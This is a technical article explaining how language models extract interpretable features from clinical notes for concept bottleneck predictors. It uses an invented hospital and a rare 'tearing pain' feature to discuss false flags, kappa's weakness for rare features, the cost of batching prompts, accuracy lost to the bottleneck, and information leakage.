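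BC-LLM's acceptance test is more favorable to rare features. Suppose a one-feature model uses "takes five or more medicines" and the algorithm considers replacing it with tearing pain. In a typical held-out half of 5,000 notes, the change would make the outcomes thousands of times as probable under the model, even though the medicines feature has the higher AUC. The likelihood increases this much because tearing pain raises the predicted risk of a few patients from about 5% to 60%. With 1,000 notes in total, as in the readmission test, the result would depend more on luck, because the held-out half would have a 22% chance of containing no cases of tearing pain.

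The greater risk is that tearing pain never reaches that test. The keyphrase regression penalises large weights, which puts phrases that occur in only a few notes at a disadvantage. One of the example prompts in Feng and colleagues also tells the language model not to propose a feature that agrees with an existing one more than 95% of the time. The rule is meant to prevent duplicates such as "high blood pressure" and "hypertension". But two unrelated rare features also agree on almost every note, because both are nearly always absent. If 1% of notes mention coughing up blood and 0.3% mention tearing pain, the two features agree on at least 98.7% of notes. Taken literally, the rule would exclude tearing pain if coughing up blood was already on the list.

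A source that does not depend on the sample avoids these problems. Sudden tearing pain is a textbook sign of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. A doctor would list it from memory, and a language model asked for warning signs probably would too. General knowledge helps much less with a rare danger specific to the hospital, such as a faulty batch of catheters, because the only evidence may be in a handful of notes.

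## Measuring each feature with a language model

Once "sudden tearing chest or back pain" is on the list of candidate features, the extractor has to record a 1 or a 0 for each of the invented hospital's 10,000 notes. The predictor then uses the wrong entries in the same way as the correct ones.

### Turning a definition into a question

A typical prompt contains a definition of the feature, the permitted answers and the text. *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning* (Balek, Sýkora and colleagues, 2024) includes a prompt for grading the methodological rigour of a research paper. The prompt defines rigour as the soundness of the logic in the abstract and ends with the abstract. The answer must be "low", "medium" or "high" in a fixed format, so that a program can copy it into a table.

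Graded answers suit properties that come in degrees, but they are harder to apply consistently. The rigour prompt explains only the two ends of the scale, so the point where "medium" starts may differ from one language model to another. A note either describes tearing pain or doesn't, so a yes/no answer suits that feature.

Even a yes/no question needs careful wording. The answer to "Does the note mention tearing pain?" is yes if the note says "denies tearing pain", or if it says the patient's father had tearing pain. It is safer to ask whether this patient has had sudden, tearing chest or back pain in the current illness. But if the question requires the word "tearing", the model will answer no for a patient who said that something ripped.

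Misses of that kind are common with rare findings. In *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes* (2026), reviewers examined 271 findings that the system had missed. Only 3% were clear statements that the language model had overlooked. Most of the others were missed because of how doctors write notes, such as "both feet appear to be small" instead of the standard term "short foot". Some findings were not in the notes at all, so no prompt could recover them.

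A model's answers can also change when the prompt is reworded but the feature's definition stays the same. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) used three prompts to extract the same 17 features from hospital discharge summaries: one in continuous prose, one that asked for supporting quotations first, and one in the form of a questionnaire. The median agreement between prompts, measured by Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect), was 0.69 for a small model and 0.68 for a larger one, so using the larger model didn't make the answers less dependent on wording overall.

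Each of Murin's features could be "yes", "no" or "not documented". Most of the disagreement was about whether a note ruled out a finding or didn't mention it, and this disagreement largely disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented". The study had no human labels, so it could measure how stable the answers were but not how many were right.

*ClinStructor* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) instead gives the language model a whole admission note with 50 questions and tells it to answer "N/A" if the note lacks the information. In a logistic regression, a separate "not stated" value means two columns for each feature, one for "yes" and one for "no", with both at 0 when the note doesn't mention the feature. The extra column can be informative, because a doctor who writes "no tearing pain" has probably considered a torn aorta. But the column's weight then partly reflects the doctor's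 suspicion, much as the Glasgow Coma Scale feature reflected how staff write notes. If only the presence of the finding matters, merging "no" and "not stated" gives a more stable column.

### Many questions in one call

Asking one question per call is cautious but expensive. Suppose the hospital wants 20 features from each of 10,000 notes, and the model costs $1 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Suppose also that a note averages 2,000 tokens and a question 100. One question per call takes 200,000 calls and 420 million tokens, which costs $420. Ten questions per call takes 20,000 calls and 60 million tokens, which costs $60, because the extractor processes each note twice instead of 20 times.

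Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested how asking several questions in one call affects accuracy, using eight language models and 3,962 tweets labelled by experts. With up to ten questions per call, accuracy stayed within 2.2 percentage points of the one-question result for every model except GPT-5-nano. With 25 questions, GPT-5-nano lost 15.5 points and the other seven models lost between 1.6 and 6.1. A four-question prompt padded to the same length did as well as the unpadded version, so the loss came from asking many questions at once. Feng and colleagues put ten candidates in each query, which is just within the range where accuracy changed little for most models.

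A call can also contain several texts. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) explains that putting b texts in each call divides the cost of the shared instructions by b. With 100 tweets per call, six of Pipal's eight models lost less than two points, at a saving of over 80%. Hospitals would save less, because a long note costs far more to process than the instructions.

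Neither result is very reassuring about rare features. If asking ten questions per call lowered accuracy by two points, and every added error were a false flag, tearing pain would gain 200 false flags on top of its 30 true cases. Pipal's test couldn't reliably detect such a problem, because one of its rare categories had only 35 tweets, which the paper describes as too few for a dependable score.

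### Checking against human labels

People have to answer the same questions about a sample of the texts to measure how often the extractor is wrong. McInerney and colleagues could not compute an AUC for some features because none of the 50 reports their radiologist had labelled contained them. A random sample of 50 notes from the invented hospital has a 14% chance of including at least one case of tearing pain. Diagnosis codes provide free labels for some features, but they are noisy, and the extractor may look wrong when the code is wrong.

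People also disagree with each other, which limits any extractor's measured performance. In *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians judged whether each of 300 sentences from hospital notes was reflected in the doctor's summary of the stay. They agreed with a kappa of 0.647, while GPT-5-mini's agreement with each clinician was lower, at 0.454 and 0.414. Agreement should be higher on a more concrete question, such as how many medicines a patient takes.

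### Why rare features are the hardest to measure

The extractor's *specificity* for a feature is the share of inputs without that feature that it leaves unflagged. Suppose the extractor has 95% recall and 99% specificity for both of the hospital's features.

| | Five or more medicines | Tearing pain |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with the feature | 4,000 | 30 |
| True flags | 3,800 | 28 |
| False flags | 60 | 100 |
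| Precision | 98% | 22% |
| Actual risk with the feature | 6.5% | 60% |
| Apparent risk among flagged notes | 6.5% | 17% |

The extractor wrongly flags 1% of the notes without the feature. For tearing pain, that is 1% of 9,970 notes, or about 100 false flags, compared with 28 true ones. The patients with false flags have the ordinary risk of about 4.8%, so they lower the risk among flagged notes from 60% to 17%. In a logistic regression on this feature alone, the weight falls from 3.39 to 1.40. Anyone reading the model would conclude that tearing pain multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by about 4, when the true figure is about 30.

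With recall r, specificity s and prevalence p, the general formula is

precision = rp / (rp + (1 − s)(1 − p))

When p is small, precision depends much more on the specificity s than on recall. Increasing recall to 100% would raise the precision for tearing pain from 22% to only 23%, while increasing specificity to 99.9% would raise it to 74%.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, found the same asymmetry in simulations of a related problem. They graded a perfect diagnostic model against imperfect language-model labels. At a prevalence of 10%, labels with perfect recall and 90% specificity made the model appear to catch only 53% of cases. They advise writing prompts that maximise specificity when labelling rare findings. But stricter wording in a single prompt usually lowers recall, which is a problem when the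 hospital has only 30 cases.

### Pancreatitis in intensive care

Hospitals often fail to record acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a form of lung failure. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tried to identify past cases among 1,953 intensive-care patients with respiratory failure. An expert clinician had reviewed the patients' records and diagnosed ARDS in 1,030 of the patients. The team started with a bottleneck of 14 features based on tabular data, such as scores for how badly each organ was failing. They then had Llama 3 answer eight yes/no questions about each patient's notes and passed the answers to the predictor.

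The eight new features raised accuracy from 0.69 to 0.79. On a separate group of 50 patients, accuracy was 0.80 with them and 0.68 without. One of the eight, the overall impression of whether the patient had ARDS, paraphrases the label. Adding only that feature raised accuracy to 0.73, but adding only pneumonia raised it to 0.76, so the gain did not depend on the paraphrase.

The team compared three of the eight features with expert labels because checking all eight was not feasible. The last column below is derived from the other three columns.

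| Feature | Prevalence | Recall | Precision | Implied specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 39.8% | 0.97 | 0.56 | 50% |
| Cardiac failure | 34.4% | 0.92 | 0.53 | 57% |
| Pancreatitis | 2.71% | 0.96 | 0.24 | 92% |

Llama was much better at ruling out pancreatitis than pneumonia, but three in four of its pancreatitis flags were wrong. Among 1,000 such patients, 27 would have pancreatitis. Llama would flag 26 of them, along with about 82 patients who did not have it. Its accuracy on this feature was 0.92, lower than the 0.97 it would get by answering "no" for every patient.

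Two design choices probably added to the false flags. The prompt asked whether the text "suggests" the condition, which makes a "yes" more likely when the note only raises a suspicion. The team also split long notes into chunks and set the feature to 1 if any chunk got a "yes", so each extra chunk added another chance of a false flag. McInerney's team similarly took the highest soft value from up to four chunks. If each of the hospital's notes needed four chunks, and the extractor had 99% specificity on each chunk with independent errors, its specificity for a whole note would be about 96%. The tearing pain feature would then have about 390 false flags instead of 100.

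Narain and colleagues emphasise that the extractor caught most of the true cases of pancreatitis, a known trigger of ARDS. Adding only this feature left accuracy at 0.68, about the same as without any features from the notes. The false flags may not explain this, since fewer than 3% of patients have pancreatitis and even a perfect extractor could hardly change overall accuracy. False flags can still matter a great deal for an individual patient. In one of the paper's case studies, a false flag for cardiac arrest turned a correct ARDS diagnosis into a missed one, and removing the flag restored the correct diagnosis.

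### Why agreement looks worse for rare features

Human labels are expensive, so some teams have two annotators, often two language models, apply a definition separately and drop the feature if they disagree too much. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose that a feature has prevalence p, and that each annotator gives the wrong answer with probability e. The errors are independent and equally likely whether or not the feature is present. Each annotator then answers "yes" with probability

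q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

The annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so Pₒ = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e). Two unrelated annotators who each answered "yes" with probability q would agree with probability Pₑ = q² + (1 − q)² = 1 − 2q(1 − q). Substituting these gives

κ = (q(1 − q) − e(1 − e)) / (q(1 − q))

Since q can also be written as e + p(1 − 2e), the top of the fraction simplifies, and

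κ = p(1 − p)(1 − 2e)² / (q(1 − q))

With an error rate of 1%, the hospital's two features come out like this:

| | Five or more medicines | Tearing pain |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators answer "yes" | 3,921 notes | 30 notes |
| Both answer "no" | 5,881 notes | 9,772 notes |
| They disagree | 198 notes | 198 notes |
| Observed agreement | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 51.9% | 97.4% |
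| Kappa | 0.96 | 0.22 |

*Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement* (Wang, Xu and Yang, 2026) applies a cut-off of 0.70 to pairs of language models. The same cut-off would keep the medicines feature and reject tearing pain, although the annotators make the same number of mistakes on both. The medicines feature can pass with an error rate of nearly 8%, while tearing pain needs one below about 0.13%. A cut-off can therefore filter out rare features even if it isn't based on frequency.

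When p and e are both small, kappa is close to each annotator's precision. Here kappa is 0.22 and precision is 0.23, so most of the flags in this column are false, and the hospital shouldn't use it as it stands. But the low kappa isn't a reason to conclude that the definition is unclear and drop the feature, because a better measurement might make it usable.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, which *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) traces to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two annotators mostly agreed, but kappa fell to zero in some subsets because one of them had given the same answer every time. Murin's kappa summary excluded features with fewer than ten "yes" answers across the three prompts. This is sensible for a summary, but it leaves the rarest features without a reliability score. In 1,000 of the hospital's notes, about three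 would mention tearing pain, so even if all three prompts caught every mention, there would be only nine "yes" answers.

Other coefficients avoid the paradox but can be high even when the extractors miss every case of a rare feature. *RupeeBias* (2026) uses a prevalence-adjusted kappa, (kPₒ − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the number of possible answers. With two answers, both of the hospital's features score 0.96. But two extractors that answered "no" to every note would score a perfect 1 while missing all 30 cases of tearing pain. They would also score 1 on Gwet's AC1, another popular substitute. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) relays a warning from the statisticians Vach and Gerke that AC1 assumes a different model of chance agreement, so it measures something different from kappa rather than correcting it.

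I would rather the hospital kept kappa and changed the sample.

It could take the 30 notes that mention tearing pain and add 45 that don't, for a prevalence of 40%. With the same 1% error rate, the expected kappa is then 0.96, the same as for the medicines feature. The 30 notes have to come from a source other than the two annotators, such as a keyword search or the diagnosis codes for a torn aorta, with a doctor confirming each one. If one annotator's flags determined the sample, it would contain all of that annotator's false flags and few of its correct "no" answers. The other 45 notes should include some near misses, such as patients with a different kind of chest pain, or the test will be too easy.

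An enriched sample shows whether two annotators understand the definition the same way. It gives little information about the false-flag rate in ordinary notes, because 45 notes are too few to distinguish a specificity of 99% from one of 99.9%. A doctor would have to check about 300 ordinary notes and find no false flags to rule out a false-flag rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 notes.

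### Checking the flags twice

Checking only the notes that the extractor has flagged takes much less work. The first pass at the hospital produces 128 flags for tearing pain, 28 of them true. A second, stricter prompt could instruct the model to quote the exact words that describe the pain and determine whether they refer to this patient and this illness. Suppose this second pass keeps 95% of the true flags and rejects 90% of the false ones.

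| | After the first pass | After the second check |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 28 | 27 |
| False flags | 100 | 10 |
| Precision | 22% | 73% |
| Recall | 95% | 90% |
| Apparent risk among flagged notes | 17% | 45% |
| Weight in the one-feature model | 1.40 | 2.78 |

The second check adds 128 calls to the original 10,000. For the medicines feature, the same procedure would remove few errors for the number of calls it needs, because only 60 of the 3,860 flags are false.

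So few notes are flagged that people can do the second check. In *MIMIC-RD* (2026), a language-model system searched clinical notes for mentions of rare diseases, and four medical students then verified what it found. At two minutes a note, a doctor could read the hospital's 128 flagged notes in a little over four hours. If the doctor made no mistakes, the apparent risk would return to about 60%.

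Lin and colleagues look for important facts that a machine-written summary has left out, and they do it in two steps, mainly to save money. A small trained model ranks every sentence in the record by importance, and a language model then checks only the top 100 against the summary. This costs $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, about a sixth of the cost of having a language model score every sentence.

A second prompt helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first. If half of the 100 false flags come from phrases that both prompts misread in the same way, about 55 remain, and precision reaches only 33%. Using a different language model may help, and so may asking for a quotation, which a person can compare with the note.

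A second check also can't recover a case that the first pass missed. The first question should therefore be fairly loose and include everyday words such as "ripping", and the second should be strict. Random sampling is very unlikely to find missed cases, because there are perhaps one or two among nearly 9,900 unflagged notes. Searching those notes for keywords, or checking the unflagged patients who later turned out to have a torn aorta, is much more likely to find them.

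## What the bottleneck costs in accuracy

Even if a doctor corrected every feature value at the invented hospital, the predictor may still do worse than a model that reads the whole notes, because a short list of features leaves out most of each note. Researchers usually measure this loss of accuracy by training an unrestricted model on the same data and comparing the scores. The comparison can mislead, because some bottlenecks regain accuracy by using information that their feature names don't describe.

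### Missing features, coarse values and simple predictors

A predictor can't use a feature that isn't on the list. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measured this loss by training predictors on true feature values, so that extraction errors could not affect the results. With all 112 attributes, a predictor identified essentially every bird in the photographs that Koh's team had used, but with only 22, its accuracy was 84%. On images of skin lesions, removing eight of 18 features lowered accuracy from 99.9% to 84%. The near-perfect score for the birds is partly due to the majority-vote labels from Koh's team, which left the predictor only 200 fixed patterns to tell apart, one for each species.

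Coarse values lose information even when the right feature is on the list. "Over 65" is equally true of patients aged 66 and 95, although their risks differ. This is one reason McInerney's team lost AUC when it switched from soft to hard values.

A simple predictor can also miss combinations of features. Suppose the risk of a brain bleed is 40% for patients who have a head injury and take a blood thinner, and 5% for everyone else. To predict 5% for everyone else, a logistic regression has to give both features a weight of zero, so it also predicts 5% for patients with both. In two sets of computer-generated images, Parisini and colleagues changed the rule that determines the right answer so that it depended more on combinations of features. The accuracy of a linear predictor given the true feature values fell from 100% to 81% in one set and 86% in the other. In a language-model bottleneck,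 this is easy to fix by adding "head injury while taking a blood thinner" as a separate feature.

None of this makes a loss inevitable. In the notation of information theory,

I(g(x); y) ≤ I(x; y)

where I(a; b), the *mutual information*, is the amount that knowing a reveals about b. The features g(x) come from the input x, so they can't contain more information about the outcome y than x does. But they can contain just as much, if what they leave out is irrelevant to y. The inequality also describes an ideal predictor with unlimited data. With few training cases, a bottleneck can do better than an unrestricted model, because it has fewer weights to estimate and its features draw on outside knowledge. Yang's team saw this with one training image per class.

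### Must interpretability cost accuracy?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that a model need not be less accurate to be interpretable. Rudin wrote that when the data consist of meaningful columns, logistic regressions and short lists of rules often do about as well as neural networks. For example, a set of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. Rudin added that people who can read a model notice mistakes in the data, and that fixing them can raise accuracy.

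A more theoretical part of the argument concerns the *Rashomon set*, the set of models that are almost as accurate as the best one:

R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here F contains all the models under consideration, L is the error, f* is the model with the lowest error and ε is a small tolerance. Rudin argued that if many different models belong to this set, at least one is probably readable.

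In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues produced several equally accurate bottleneck models from a single training run, and the models reached their predictions in different ways. A designer can therefore sometimes choose a more sensible bottleneck without losing accuracy. However, all of these models could still be less accurate than an unrestricted model.

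Researchers who build bottlenecks for images and text mostly report that the bottlenecks still reduce accuracy. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) explain that performance suffers when the list of features leaves out ones relevant to the task. Some designs add a side channel that carries other information past the bottleneck, but this makes the predictions less interpretable. Antonio De Santis, who led a 2026 project at MIT on bottlenecks for images, told Engineers Ireland that black-box models still outperform his team's.

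The main difference is where the features come from. Most of Rudin's examples use tables whose columns already mean something, although the paper also describes an image classifier that compares parts of a picture with parts of known examples. For a hospital note, someone first has to find the right features. A bottleneck that loses accuracy doesn't refute Rudin, since a better list of features might exist. But a designer has to use a list that somebody has found, and experiments can only measure how much accuracy those lists lose.

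### Fifty questions about intensive-care patients

ClinStructor provides one such measurement for hospital notes. K and colleagues used it to predict which intensive-care patients would die, from information known at admission. They sampled 1,000 notes, half of them about patients who died, and had a language model suggest 20 questions for each note, each with a short name, such as "age", and an importance score between 0 and 1. The program grouped suggestions with the same wording or name, added up the scores in each group, and kept the 50 groups with the highest totals. A question could therefore rank highly partly because the model suggested it often.

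Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B each wrote a list of 50 questions and answered them for every patient. The team trained smaller language models to predict death from the answers, and trained the same models on the whole notes for comparison. The training data covered 7,078 patients and the test data covered 2,050.

| Questions and answers from | Predictor | AUC from 50 answers | AUC from whole note |
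|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Best model | 0.860 | 0.889 |
| Llama | Smallest model (1 billion parameters) | 0.819 | 0.862 |
| Qwen | Best model | 0.869 | 0.882 |
| Qwen | Smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) | 0.815 | 0.856 |

The bottleneck raised the best models' share of wrongly ranked pairs of patients from 11.1% to 14.0% with Llama's questions and from 11.8% to 13.1% with Qwen's. For the smallest models, the share rose more, by about 4 percentage points, even though a list of answers is shorter and better organised than a note and might be expected to help a weak model more than a strong one.

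K and colleagues also tried shorter lists.

| Questions used | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC with Llama's list | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.853 | 0.856 | 0.854 |
| AUC with Qwen's list | 0.741 | 0.849 | 0.850 | 0.848 | 0.869 |

The conclusion that ten questions predict nearly as well as 50 holds for Llama's list, but Qwen's top ten did much worse. This is possibly because Qwen's top ten included family history and allergies, while the patient's primary diagnosis ranked 13th. About 40% of Llama's answers and 50% of Qwen's were "N/A", so even the full lists gave only 25 to 30 informative answers of the 50 for an average patient.

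These results are weak evidence of how much accuracy a logistic regression would lose, because ClinStructor's predictor is a fine-tuned language model. It processes all the questions and answers as one text, and the answer to "What is the patient's medical history?" can be a whole paragraph. The comparison therefore mostly measures the accuracy lost because the questions leave out information, and little of the loss from coarse values or a simple predictor. A doctor can see what information the predictor had, but not how each answer affected the prediction.

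K and colleagues suggest a predictor that processes each answer separately and adds up the results, which would show how much each answer contributed. They also consider restricting answers to numbers and categories so that a simpler model could use them. They expect this would require many more questions and might reduce accuracy further.

Some of the accuracy lost by using ClinStructor may not be worth keeping. Clinical notes can reveal the outcome, for instance by describing a patient's condition as critical, and they often mention race or gender. A model trained on whole notes can use any of this information. With ClinStructor, a reviewer can remove an inappropriate question before training.

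### Ten text-classification tasks

Wang and colleagues compared bottlenecks with unrestricted models on ten tasks, with 1,000 texts per task. Their method, LLM-assisted Feature Discovery (LFD), uses the 0.70 kappa cut-off described earlier. In most rounds, a language model compares pairs of moderately similar texts that have different labels, and proposes a feature that could explain the difference in labels. Some features are search patterns, such as one that finds a final game score. Others are rules for reading a text, such as checking whether it cites a law without telling a personal story.

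The program drops any reading rule that fails the kappa cut-off. It keeps a remaining feature only if adding it to the features already accepted improves predictions.

The comparison included Text Bottleneck Models, the method from Ludan's team that learns from mistakes. It also included a sparse probe, a linear model that uses a few of the 3,072 numbers in a text's embedding. These numbers have no names, so the probe isn't interpretable in the same sense. The scores below are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 0.5. The number of features is in brackets.

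| Task | Text Bottleneck Models | LFD | Sparse probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing advertisements | 0.540 (9) | 0.665 (22) | 0.585 |
| Loan applications | 0.700 (6) | 0.775 (3) | 0.715 |
| Science and technology news | 0.835 (9) | 0.855 (26) | 0.915 |
| Gaslighting | 0.530 (6) | 0.605 (17) | 0.620 |
| Sports news | 0.980 (2) | 0.885 (33) | 0.990 |
| World news | 0.830 (4) | 0.810 (23) | 0.915 |
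| Business news | 0.795 (6) | 0.750 (20) | 0.895 |
| Consumer complaints | 0.550 (5) | 0.565 (21) | 0.630 |
| Sarcasm | 0.705 (6) | 0.575 (15) | 0.750 |
| Deceptive reviews | 0.605 (9) | 0.600 (22) | 0.870 |
| Mean | 0.707 | 0.708 | 0.790 |

Predictions from named features scored about eight points lower than the probe on average, but the gap varied greatly between tasks. LFD beat the probe on advertisements and, with only three features, on loan applications. It did far worse than the probe on deceptive reviews and sarcasm, which Wang and colleagues attribute to signals that lie in context, tone and combinations of cues. Each task used a single split of the data, so small differences are weak evidence.

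The tie between the two bottleneck methods also calls for some caution, because LFD used a median of 21.5 features while Text Bottleneck Models used six. LFD also selects features with LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, whereas Text Bottleneck Models use a linear predictor that is easier to read.

### When a feature restates the question

Several of the high scores for Text Bottleneck Models came from features that paraphrased the label. On sports news, the feature "mention of athlete or sports team" scored 0.972 by itself, and adding the other feature raised the score only to 0.980. The extractor was in effect classifying the article as sport or not, and the predictor passed on the result.

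Wang and colleagues flagged a feature as a near-paraphrase of the label if their absolute correlation was above 0.60. Text Bottleneck Models had at least one such feature on each of the four news tasks. On the other six tasks, Text Bottleneck Models had a mean score of 0.605 and LFD had 0.631. No LFD feature had a correlation above 0.59, even though the team had switched off the rule that would have rejected near-paraphrases.

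A feature that correlates strongly with the answer isn't necessarily a paraphrase of it, because an excellent explanation would also correlate strongly. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) argue in *ANYBOTTLE* that if one broad property really does separate the classes, a feature describing it is sufficient. In the hospital's case, "the scan shows a torn aorta" would correlate strongly with a diagnosis of aortic dissection, and a doctor could check it. "The patient probably has aortic dissection" would correlate just as strongly, but it only restates the diagnosis.

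Another safeguard is to compare each feature's wording with the class names. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a filter that removes any feature whose embedding has a similarity above 0.85 to that of a class name. This should catch obvious restatements, but a paraphrase could pass.

Wang and colleagues had 38 people rate how close each feature's meaning was to the answer, from 1 (almost the same) to 5 (independent). LFD's features got higher ratings on all ten tasks. On sarcasm, four of the six features from Text Bottleneck Models got a rating of 1, including "mock sincerity" and "subtle irony". Predicting from "mock sincerity" alone scored 0.713, slightly more than predicting from all six features together.

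Another 194 raters tested whether people could apply the definitions consistently. At least three people applied each feature to the same 25 texts.

| Task | Agreement between | LFD kappa | Text Bottleneck Models kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Two people | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Sarcasm | People and language model | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Science and technology news | Two people | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Science and technology news | People and language model | 0.84 | 0.43 |

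Much of LFD's advantage may come from its search patterns, which are easy to apply. On science and technology news, the five LFD reading rules with enough human ratings to analyse separately had a mean kappa of 0.39 between two people, lower than the 0.45 for Text Bottleneck Models. Two language models agreed on the same rules with a kappa of 0.75, so they probably shared interpretations that people did not. Passing LFD's agreement test therefore doesn't guarantee that people will understand a rule the same way.

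For 1,000 texts, LFD costs $5 to $15 and takes three to ten hours, while Text Bottleneck Models cost $1 to $2. Clearer features could justify the expense for a task such as reviewing credit decisions, even with no gain in accuracy.

### Getting close with fewer features

Stammer and colleagues designed AnyBottle to find a small set of features that reproduces the predictions of a black-box model, called the teacher. It starts with the units of a sparse autoencoder, as HypotheSAEs does. In each round, it looks for inputs on which the current bottleneck differs most from the teacher, and for parts of those inputs that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck. It then scores the units that are active there by

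sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖

where cⱼ contains the values of unit j for all the inputs and R contains the part of the teacher's output that the current features can't explain. The unit with the highest score joins the list. A language-model agent names the units only after the selection is complete.

AnyBottle matched its teacher on most of six image datasets, came within two points on two, and beat it on one. In a news-classification task, it used about 94 features to reach a balanced accuracy of 90.4%, within 0.2 points of the teacher. A linear model with 31,477 units did no better. On sentences from medical abstracts, AnyBottle matched the teacher at 76.0% with 100 features.

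The number of features a prediction needs also varies. Stammer's team trained the predictor to work with any number of features from the start of the list, so it can stop when it is confident enough. It identified a gorilla with over 90% confidence from two features, but needed 14 to reach 95% on a difficult picture of a polar bear. For skin lesions, it needed 135 features to reach 90% of its own full accuracy.

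AnyBottle's names don't fully describe the values that its predictor uses. To test the names on text, the researchers had a language model predict each feature's values on new documents from the feature's description alone. The predictions had a correlation with the actual values of 0.47 for news and 0.53 for medical abstracts. AnyBottle therefore shows that a few units can preserve accuracy, but not that a few named properties can.

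Gao, Huang and colleagues (*J-Miner*, 2026) found a similar pattern when they explained finished text classifiers instead of replacing them. Across six tasks, a rule with one internal variable reproduced 76.7% of a classifier's decisions on average, a rule with two reproduced 81.1%, and a rule with 16 reproduced 88.8%. The first few variables accounted for most of the agreement. The variables' names can mislead here too. For one negative text, the variables "worse" and "amazing" were both active although neither word appeared.

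The MIT project ties each feature's value more closely to its name. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) also began with a black-box image model and a sparse autoencoder. GPT-4.1 compared images that activated each unit with images that did not, then named the unit. The team then had GPT-4.1 label up to about 1,000 images for each named feature and trained a new extractor on those labels.

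| Images | Black box | Five features per prediction | Average for 5 to 30 features | Best earlier method with five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.2% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet (everyday objects and animals) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% | 62.2% |

With about five features per prediction, accuracy fell by three points for birds, four for ImageNet and nearly seven for skin lesions. Earlier methods lost much more at the same limit. The limit is an average, meaning that five features account for at least 95% of the decision on average. The full list for birds started with 278 features.

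Short explanations made some errors easy to find. In one case, the model misclassified a skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that feature to zero produced the right diagnosis.

### How leakage hides the cost

A small loss of accuracy is reassuring only if the predictor relies on the information the feature names describe. Parisini and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies, using features such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list of features. In training, the model could reduce its errors by encoding information about the spread in the exact values of the tumour feature. Its accuracy would then suggest the list was complete. But a doctor who corrected the tumour feature would also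 erase the information about the spread, and the recommendation could change for a reason unrelated to the correction.

Joint training makes such leakage more likely. The extractor and predictor learn together by minimising

λ × (error on the features) + (error on the final answer)

When λ is small, the extractor gains more by helping the predictor than by describing the features faithfully. It can do both if the values are soft. Suppose it gives a visible feature the value 0.90 when one answer is right and 0.99 when another is. A person reads both values as "yes", so the feature looks perfectly accurate, but the predictor can distinguish the two values.

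*Concept embedding models* let the extractor pass on even more information by representing each feature as a list of numbers instead of one. Their developers say this avoids the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but Parisini and colleagues argue that the models simply favour accuracy. They cite a test on bird photographs in which removing up to 90% of the labelled features left accuracy essentially unchanged, which suggests that most of the useful information was not in the features as named.

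A language model that answers fixed questions doesn't learn from the predictor's errors, so it avoids the problem of joint training. But its soft values can still leak information, as in the example of the bird without a gray breast.

Hard labels can also leak if the process that assigns them depends on the answer. De Santis and colleagues give the example of VLG-CBM, an earlier method for images that assigns features to classes and then looks for each feature only in images of its assigned classes. A feature that can appear only in pictures of crows is nearly a label for "crow", whatever its name. When they replaced the feature names with random words, the model still reached nearly black-box accuracy on birds, using one or two features per prediction. Its accuracy dropped substantially when they looked for every feature in every image.

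### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues propose two measures. They use *entropy*, written H, which measures uncertainty, along with mutual information. If cᵢ is the true value of feature i and ĉᵢ is the value that the predictor receives, the *concepts-task leakage* (CTL) is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y))

The CTL is the information about the answer that the extracted values carry beyond what the true feature provides, as a share of the total uncertainty about the answer. At the invented hospital, the true tearing-pain feature removes only 1.7% of the uncertainty about which patients will have a bad outcome, because so few patients have tearing pain. If the extractor's soft values removed 20%, the CTL would be about 0.18, and most of the information those values carry about outcomes would have nothing to do with tearing pain.

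The other measure, *interconcept leakage* (ICL), compares pairs of features:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

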